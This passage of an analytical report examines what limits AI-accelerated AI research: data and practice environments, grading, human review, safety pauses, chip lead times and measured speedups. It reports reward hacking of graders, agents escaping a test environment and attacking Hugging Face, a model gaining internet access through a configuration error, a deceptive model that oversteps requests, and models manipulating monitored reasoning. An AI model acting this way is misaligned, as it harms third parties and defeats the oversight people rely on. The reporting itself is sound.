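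Davidson's 20 percent estimate could be too high, because he treats improving software and training the next model as sequential steps, though researchers can do both at once. It could also be far too low, because he assumes that a training run that needs half the computation can finish in half the time. If steps that must happen in order prevent this, retraining would slow the acceleration much more.

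## Could data work and the judging of results become the slowest steps?

A lab has to prepare data before it can train a better model, and this work may not speed up as much as coding. For pre-training, it means collecting text and filtering out the parts that would teach a model little. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026, compares public collections of text from different years. The 2019 collection contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection contains text from scrapes of the whole internet that a trained classifier picked out as most likely to improve a model.

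For post-training, labs pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and show how they would answer them. The labs also buy or build practice environments for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

### Practice environments

A practice environment is software for the model to act in, such as a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader. For example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb, and the grader would check its answer.

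Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs about this work for an Epoch AI newsletter. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, though a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to write.

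Tasks also stop being useful as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70 percent of the time. If models improved ten times as fast, a lab would need harder tasks ten times as often.

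AI models already do some of this work, such as generating training text, writing code for environments and grading attempts. But one founder said the number one bottleneck is maintaining quality while making more tasks. The founder said that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard. A grader also has to withstand reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In coding tasks, for example, a model can look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of revision.

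Somebody also has to check the data that AI prepares. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used AI models to extract descriptions of thousands of research methods from papers. When they compared the descriptions in their test set with the original papers, they found that about 8 percent were wrong and another 4 percent were incomplete. One described a component that the method didn't have. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a lab has to keep checking to know whether they do.

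### Is "algorithmic progress" mostly better data?

How much a data bottleneck matters depends partly on how much of AI's progress has come from data. Forecasters usually split progress into more computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that a large part of the second category is really better data. For example, Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger and better-targeted training data, including a great deal of synthetic maths and code. He bases this judgement on experience and acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence for it.

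Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. In the formula, algorithmic progress has the same effect as giving a lab more data:

effective data = D × e^(b × t)

Here D is the number of tokens in the training set, t is the number of years since a starting date, and b is the rate of progress. If b were 0.7, each token would be as useful after a year as two were at the start. A similar term covers the size of the model.

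Cunningham and colleagues cite this study to argue that most algorithmic progress makes data go further, so data need not become a bottleneck. They contrast it with Millidge's view, but both could be right about the past. The formula includes only the amount of data, the size of the model and the date, so effective data rises whether labs find better ways to learn from the same text or find better text. The difference matters for the future, because a better learning method works on whatever data a lab has, whereas better data may take new work for every new skill.

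Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, has since moved towards Millidge's position. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that most software progress might come from better data. But Ho isn't convinced that the numbers support this, because some studies that try to exclude synthetic data still find very fast progress.

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing. Dwarkesh Podcast ran a very similar test with public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Switching to the newest data helped as much as using 12 times the computing power, and switching to the newest design helped as much as using 3.7 times. Making both changes helped as much as using about 15 times the computing power, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the two would give.

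The models in the podcast's experiment were tiny, which probably exaggerates the role of data. A small model gains a lot from careful filtering because its capacity is limited, while a large one can absorb plenty of mediocre text. Testing on tiny models also understates the value of design improvements that, like the transformer, pay off more at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. On the other hand, the experiment left out expert demonstrations, synthetic data and practice environments, which now matter a great deal to labs.

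Even if most progress has come from data, data work could still speed up. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could train models on different versions of a dataset and keep the versions that work. But there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a finite stock of text. Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress.

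### When a machine can check the answer

In subjects where a machine can check answers, such as maths and coding, reinforcement learning can partly replace human text. Chan and colleagues think AI research has a similar advantage, because agents can quickly test whether a change helps. In biology, feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

The time each test takes can greatly affect how much feedback researchers get. If a program's tests take a minute, one computer can check 1,440 attempts in a day. If an experiment on living cells takes two weeks, running it one round after another gives 26 results in a year. In AI research, an agent can find out within minutes whether it has made some code faster, but learning whether a new training method helps a large model can take weeks or months.

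There is also little data on some research skills. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that code is plentiful, but data demonstrating research taste is much scarcer. Automating research might therefore require recording researchers' screens or building practice environments for most parts of their work.

Forethought expects more data problems once AI surpasses the best human experts. Labs could no longer improve their data just by paying people who know more than the model, so AI would have to create better examples itself. Today's models also learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials and code samples, which would not yet exist for new techniques.

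Forethought thinks these problems would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months without data problems. If data problems make each one take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if data made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If the second improvement took three times as long as it would with ideal data, and the third took six times as long, each of the three would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. It seems reasonable to expect a fairly steady handicap, but there is little evidence about how hard it is to improve data that is already better than anything people can produce.

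### Many ideas, few real improvements

Graders are hard to build, and research is hard to judge, because a real success and something that only looks like one can get the same score. This matters more once agents can implement every doubtful idea, because false positives then accumulate.

Say a lab tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are real improvements. Its test detects 80 percent of the real improvements but passes 5 percent of the useless ideas by chance. The lab ends up with 16 real improvements and 49 false ones.

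Repeating the test on those 65 ideas would leave about 13 real improvements and two or three false ones, so lucky results are fairly easy to filter out. But repeating a small test doesn't show whether a gain will carry over to large models, which was the problem with the supervision method that Anthropic's agents found. The researcher with the skipping rule could get the same encouraging result every time, and then find that a large model does better with all the text. A lab needs larger runs to catch such failures, so the delay in judging results comes largely from waiting for chips.

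### Code that passes its tests

Code that passes automated tests may still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR concluded that they would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. The maintainers rejected changes that were badly written, broke other code, or didn't fix the original problem.

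That figure already allows for disagreement among reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore counted 68 percent approval as a score of 100 percent, so an agent with 34 percent approval would score 50 percent. Experienced reviewers evidently disagree a lot about what is good enough, which also makes it harder to train or test an automated reviewer against their decisions.

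The agents in the study had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments the way human programmers usually can. They were also early models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. By June 2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as code written by people.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, and these may reject other fixes that work. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked, and the tests in its sample were much more often too lenient. OpenAI adds that flaws in tests are becoming easier to detect as models improve.

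### Who reviews the agents' work?

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewing code took an hour a day in 2024, and every line still needed the same attention, it would now take eight hours. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude produces.

Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes before they enter its codebase. When Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Engineers had missed those bugs, so this would have been an improvement, but most of the bugs would still have got through. How much time automated review saves also depends on how often it raises false alarms, because somebody has to examine those too.

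### Can AI predict which ideas will work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI can forecast the results of experiments. The system had to pick which of two methods from AI conference papers had won on more of the benchmarks, without seeing the results. It was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained further on 6,000 past pairs and given a tool for looking up earlier papers. Each pair in the main test included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

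Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. Finally, they tried the system on unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented for another study. Mule and colleagues later built a similar test from public leaderboards and trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Specially trained model | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
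| 1,585 pairs from papers (Wen and colleagues) | 77% | 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training |
| 45 pairs on language-model topics (Wen and colleagues) | 64.4% | 48.9% for the experts' majority vote |
| 33 pairs with an unpublished idea (Wen and colleagues) | 63.6% | No human comparison |
| 869 pairs from leaderboards (Mule and colleagues) | 77.1% | 61.1% for GPT-5 |

The system's win over the experts is based on only 45 pairs, of which the system got 29 right and the experts' votes got 22. Using the most accurate expert on each topic would have given 27, though nobody could have known in advance who those experts were. The result for unpublished ideas is also uncertain. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

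Still, the test on unpublished ideas is the closest of these to what a lab needs. People took an average of 103 hours to implement each idea. If the 63.6 percent accuracy holds up, a lab that can test only one idea from each pair would choose the better one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if it chose at random, with almost no extra effort.

Mule and colleagues' test is easier than a lab's real choices. It leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores, but a lab often has to choose between ideas of similar quality. Its main test set also covers the same years as the training set, whereas a lab's own ideas are newer than the model's training data.

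### Where automated judging fails

The most accurate models in these studies give no reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell from 77 to 48 percent. In Mule and colleagues' study, it fell less, from 77.1 to about 71 percent. A model that only picks the better idea can help a team rank its forty ideas, but its answers don't show how to fix a promising idea that has problems.

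The model may also rely on superficial clues. Wen and colleagues tested 289 features that it might favour, such as how complex or specialised an idea is. On average, it was right 81 percent of the time when the better idea had more of the feature, and 69 percent when it didn't. So these features influence the model somewhat, but it still does well when they favour the worse idea.

A harder test would use ideas written to get high ratings from the model. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system to train other models to propose ideas, but those models might learn to write proposals that the system overrates, just as models learn to fool the graders in practice environments. Mule and colleagues had a related problem when they trained their predictor with reinforcement learning alone. It found ways to earn reward without reasoning properly, so they had to train it on worked examples first.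 Bengio and colleagues report that models have also begun to exploit loopholes in safety evaluations more often.

A lab can check for this problem by running real experiments on a sample of the proposals, which takes far fewer chips than testing every idea. The sample has to include some proposals that the model rejected, because otherwise the lab won't find out which good ideas it is throwing away.

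## How far do company decisions, safety checks and chip supply set the pace?

Even if a lab's agents could pick the best ideas, test them and check the results, the lab would still need people to decide what to do next. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also set research priorities, which largely means dividing up the chips, because giving one project more leaves fewer for the rest.

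Faster research gives these people more to decide. The researcher with the skipping rule needs a manager's approval to run a larger test, and later to include the rule in the core training run. If agents let her finish three projects in the time one used to take, she will ask for approval three times as often, and so will everyone else on her team.

Waiting times can grow much faster than the number of requests. When requests arrive at random and some take much longer to decide than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

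average time to a decision = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a group of managers can decide ten requests a week. If they receive five a week, each takes one working day on average. If they receive nine, each takes a full working week. An 80 percent rise in requests therefore makes the wait five times as long. If they receive more than ten, the backlog keeps growing.

The lab could appoint more managers or let agents approve small tests, but this works less well for decisions that depend on each other. Changes to a core training run have to work together, so ten managers can't each approve a tenth of them independently. The riskiest decisions also go to a few senior people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

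### What OpenAI stopped in July and August 2026

The best-documented case of such decisions slowing research began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training that provided containers, which are closed-off software environments where a model can run code. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions.

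OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

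More restrictions followed on August 7. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's policy then requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Staff had to move work on Astra to more secure environments, and they paused whatever didn't yet meet the standard. On August 18, a significant number of these workloads were still waiting, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run.

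In the week after August 7, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. By these figures, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Out of every 100 chips in that work, about 15 were moved off Astra-class models and about 13 of those went to other models, so the total fell by only about 2.

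OpenAI concludes that when it adds new controls, researchers find other uses for the chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the same figures measure the effect of a safety restriction inside a company that wanted it to work. The restriction seems to have done little to slow research overall that week.

But busy chips don't necessarily produce equally useful research. If the 13 redirected chips were half as useful as they would have been on Astra, the loss was about 9 percent of the work rather than 2. The starting point was also unusual, because most Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. Some of the later fall may reflect the end of those tests.

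The July restrictions were harder to work around than the August ones. Many teams needed the container service and had to rebuild their workflows before they could do much, while in August they could switch to another model. The effect of restricting one model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of losing something that every project uses.

Even the July restrictions didn't stop OpenAI's next release, GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach users in early September. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected new models soon and said the slowdown would affect later ones. Any effect on research would therefore appear in models that OpenAI had not yet trained, and outsiders can't easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary one.

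### Automatic monitoring and human approval

OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of models that use tools, which it estimates takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. At that rate, a lab that monitors all its agents and can't add chips has to run about 17 percent fewer of them. That percentage stays the same however many agents the lab has, so monitoring slows research without setting a maximum speed.

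The human part is more likely to become a bottleneck. When the monitors find a probable breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't rule out a breach within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. If agents do ten times as much work and the monitors make mistakes at the same rate, the teams will get ten times as many false alarms.

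OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Much of this monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that models write as they work. Pachocki warns that the newest models can manipulate this text and complete some complex tasks without it. If other monitoring methods don't improve quickly enough, a lab might have agents that can do research but that its managers don't dare to run.

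OpenAI soon had to pause training again. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades since July had not been enough. The suspension lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

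On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what people had asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so users may have waited only about a month longer for an upgrade.

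Shelving a finished model probably slows research less than pausing training does. The lab keeps what it learned from building the model, and may be able to use the model internally. But a deceptive model makes a poor research assistant, because people have to check more of its work.

Fixed delays matter more as research speeds up. Suppose a new generation of models takes 180 days of research followed by 30 days of safety work. If agents make the research ten times as fast but the safety work still takes 30 days, the total falls from 210 days to 48, a speedup of about 4.4. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which could shorten those 30 days, but somebody would still have to decide when to trust the models with it.

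### How long new chips take

OpenAI could lift its own restrictions in a day, but it can't get a large new supply of chips that quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long labs have to wait for more computing power, depending on how much they want to spend:

| What the lab needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
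| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Build times vary a lot between data centres. xAI built Colossus, which has more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, a site that will need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, has a lead time of four to five years. Builders can shorten the wait at a very large site by opening the first buildings while they work on the others.

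Building the power supply can take longer than building the data centre itself. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI assumed the low end of that range because demand from AI companies might remove some of the obstacles.

Equipment for a chip factory, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to install it and raise the share of chips that work. Building a factory from scratch takes about three years, and permits may add more time. American federal environmental reviews took around four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected the current political climate to make them less of a problem.

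People who live near a proposed site may also oppose its permits, power lines or water use. Epoch AI's estimates don't separately account for this opposition. Better coding agents wouldn't help a lab settle a lawsuit over a site any sooner.

Money is a limit too, because investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion. Investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then consider another. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, so investors also have to wait longer to find out whether the last expansion paid off.

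In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time, a 2.2-fold increase adds about four months, because it is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Each round of growth then takes about four months longer than the one before, so five rounds that would normally take five years take about ten.

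Epoch AI thinks the lead time might grow by as little as four months per tenfold increase. In the rough calculation, that would cut the delay from five years to less than two.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is still growing about 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. Spending can grow more slowly than capacity because chips provide about 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Spending that grows 2.2 times a year therefore buys about three times as much computing each year, close to the worldwide rate.

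### Why software forecasts hold the chips fixed

Because of these lead times, forecasters who study a software intelligence explosion often assume that the chip supply is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute.

A lab that fully automates its research in January and expects enormous progress by June can't build a data centre in that time. It has to work with the chips it already owns or has on order, so its supply depends on what managers bought a year or two before, when they didn't know how good the AI agents would be. If extra labour is a poor substitute for experiments, those purchases limit how much the agents can speed up research.

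Holding the chip supply fixed is an approximation, because earlier orders keep arriving. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows by about 35 percent in three months. A forecast of an explosion that lasts three months can reasonably ignore new chips, but a forecast of one that lasts a year should probably include them, unless the growth has stopped. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit the growth in capacity.

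### What slower growth in computing would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much slower growth in computing power would delay more capable AI. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50 percent success. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing power used for AI research grew at a steady rate.

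In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. The algorithms improve according to

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here E is experimental compute, λ describes how much additional compute helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The two effects balance when A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so in the long run algorithms can improve steadily only if experimental compute keeps growing.

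For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues put λ/β at about 0.95. They estimate that 1 percent more effective training compute makes the time horizon about 0.45 percent longer. If both kinds of computing grow by 1 percent, algorithms eventually improve by about 0.95 percent, so effective training compute grows by about 1.95 percent and the time horizon by nearly 0.9 percent. Halving the growth rate of computing would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

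Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same training methods but use very different amounts of computing. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with computing in roughly a straight line, as their model predicts, though it began to level off for the largest models. They don't consider two families decisive evidence.

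The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under these plans, computing grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI agents would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend continued. They would complete them 80 percent of the time seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after computing slows. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays would be longer still, and the milestone for week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

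The model may overestimate these delays. Growth in computing never slowed between 2019 and 2025, so the historical data can't show what happens when it does. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experimental compute is the only thing that limits better algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. In an alternative version, research staff also contribute, and their numbers grow by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving the growth in computing then reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

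But agents could increase a lab's labour much faster than hiring does. If effective labour grew tenfold a year, and computing would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold, the same formula gives a reduction of only about a quarter. This version of the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing. If the true value is lower, slower growth in computing would matter more.

The dates are also outdated, because Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon had already reached at least 16 hours by June 2026. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, agents would complete month-long tasks (about 167 hours of work) around 2028, even without acceleration. The slowdown Whitfill and colleagues describe would then have less time to delay that milestone, but it could still delay harder ones.

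### Which limits would competition relax?

Competition puts the most direct pressure on restrictions that a company imposes on itself. OpenAI's safety policy allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (Fortune, 2025). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. OpenAI was also under financial pressure. 刘 reports that its second-quarter revenue rose 18 percent to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it wasn't catching up with Anthropic.

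Yet OpenAI paused again in September and gave up a planned release. This is some evidence that a company will accept delays even when a rival is growing faster. It doesn't show how long a company would wait if the rival were about to automate its research completely.

Laws are harder to relax than company policies. OpenAI (2026) says that some of its safety practices respond to new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while other, internal practices go further. OpenAI could drop the internal practices on its own. Pachocki wants the leading labs' voluntary policies to become mandatory, with outside auditors enforcing them. But in September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

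Firms can also compete for hardware by paying more for early delivery, applying for permits before they have the money to build, or matching the construction speed of Colossus. But factories can make only so many advanced chips in a year, so a lab that outbids a rival mostly takes chips that the rival would have used. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but building them takes years.

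The quickest way for a lab to get more research computing is to move chips it already has, as OpenAI's researchers did in August. Epoch AI expected that labs could increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if their total computing grew more slowly. Eventually, a lab runs out of chips to move. Serving customers takes less than a third of Anthropic's computing budget, so moving all of those chips to research would increase its research computing by less than half and leave it with no customers to help pay for the next data centre.

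## Has AI research as a whole sped up as much as its fastest steps?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person as in the years before coding agents. Yet that April the company said AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall speed of its progress. Slow steps may be limiting the overall pace, but it is also possible that much of the extra code has little value, or that its benefits haven't reached finished models yet.

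### Code, agent hours and experiments

AI's share of new code is a poor measure of speed. If AI writes 90 percent of the code, a company could be producing as much code as before with less effort, or ten times as much. METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes that AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, although AI's share had much less room to grow. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90 percent of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

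Agent hours measure effort rather than results. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August, but a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

Experiment counts are a more direct measure of progress. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in data going back to January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of chips also grew a lot over that period. If a researcher runs three times as many experiments on twice as many chips, agents can explain at most part of the increase. The count could also rise because people run smaller experiments, so it would be more informative if experiment size were reported too.

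### From more code to more research

Kwa tried to work out how much more research a person produces when code output rises eightfold. (Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.) In his simplest model,

increase in research per person = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had agents. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, each person produces about 2.8 times as much research.

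This model sets the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work at 1, but the answer hardly changes for values from 0.5 to 2. If coding and other work are complements, people move many hours from coding to other work. To produce eight times the code in the time that remains, agents must be about 23 times as fast as people at an elasticity of 0.5. If the two are substitutes, people spend more time coding, so much slower agents can produce the same eightfold increase.

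The figure also seems to rule out a strict bottleneck. Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and people used to spend half their time on each. Even if coding took no time, they could only double the other work, so they would need at most twice as much code.

However, this argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If no more than a quarter of today's lines are useful by the old standard, useful code has at most doubled, and a strict bottleneck is again consistent with the figures. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Kwa also describes colleagues generating things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. After allowing for longer code, and for agents speeding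 up unimportant code more than important code, he gets a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate of 2.5 assumes that AI helps only with coding.

More productive researchers still share the same chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the overall speedup is the labour speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by the increase in compute to the power 0.45. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive and compute stays fixed, research as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as fast.

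### What researchers report about themselves

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of three days, but this adds little value if the project didn't need a dashboard.

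People are also bad at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, so AI probably no longer slows such programmers down, but they may still overestimate how much it helps. METR's own staff, who know about that experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR could check the public work of two people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold, and concluded that both had exaggerated. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

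Another METR study (2026) used an AI judge rather than asking people directly. The judge read 5,305 records of coding-agent sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. But the staff had chosen to do these tasks with an agent, so the estimates are weak evidence of how much AI sped up their other work.

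Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. The median was about fourfold in a poll of about 130 people for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, if taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. With Greenblatt's exponents, a real fourfold gain in research labour would speed up overall progress by about 2.1 times. The same system card put the speedup in overall progress well below 2 times, so the staff were probably describing how much they produced or how quickly, rather than how much it advanced the research. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

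### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

The best evidence on overall speedup at a single company comes from METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

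Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

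*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by the blogger nostalgebraist on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's scores may instead have sped up because the company benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering and coding agents were still too weak to be responsible. Anthropic's scores made a similar change about a year later. If agents had caused a second, general acceleration, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up twice by now, but each company's public scores show only one speedup.

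Epoch AI also found that three of the four capability measures it examined began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits Anthropic's scores quite well. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. Its case for automation would be much stronger if Anthropic's scores kept rising faster as agents took over more work, because a one-off change in training methods shouldn't cause that.

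Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. She thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

### What pretraining loss measures

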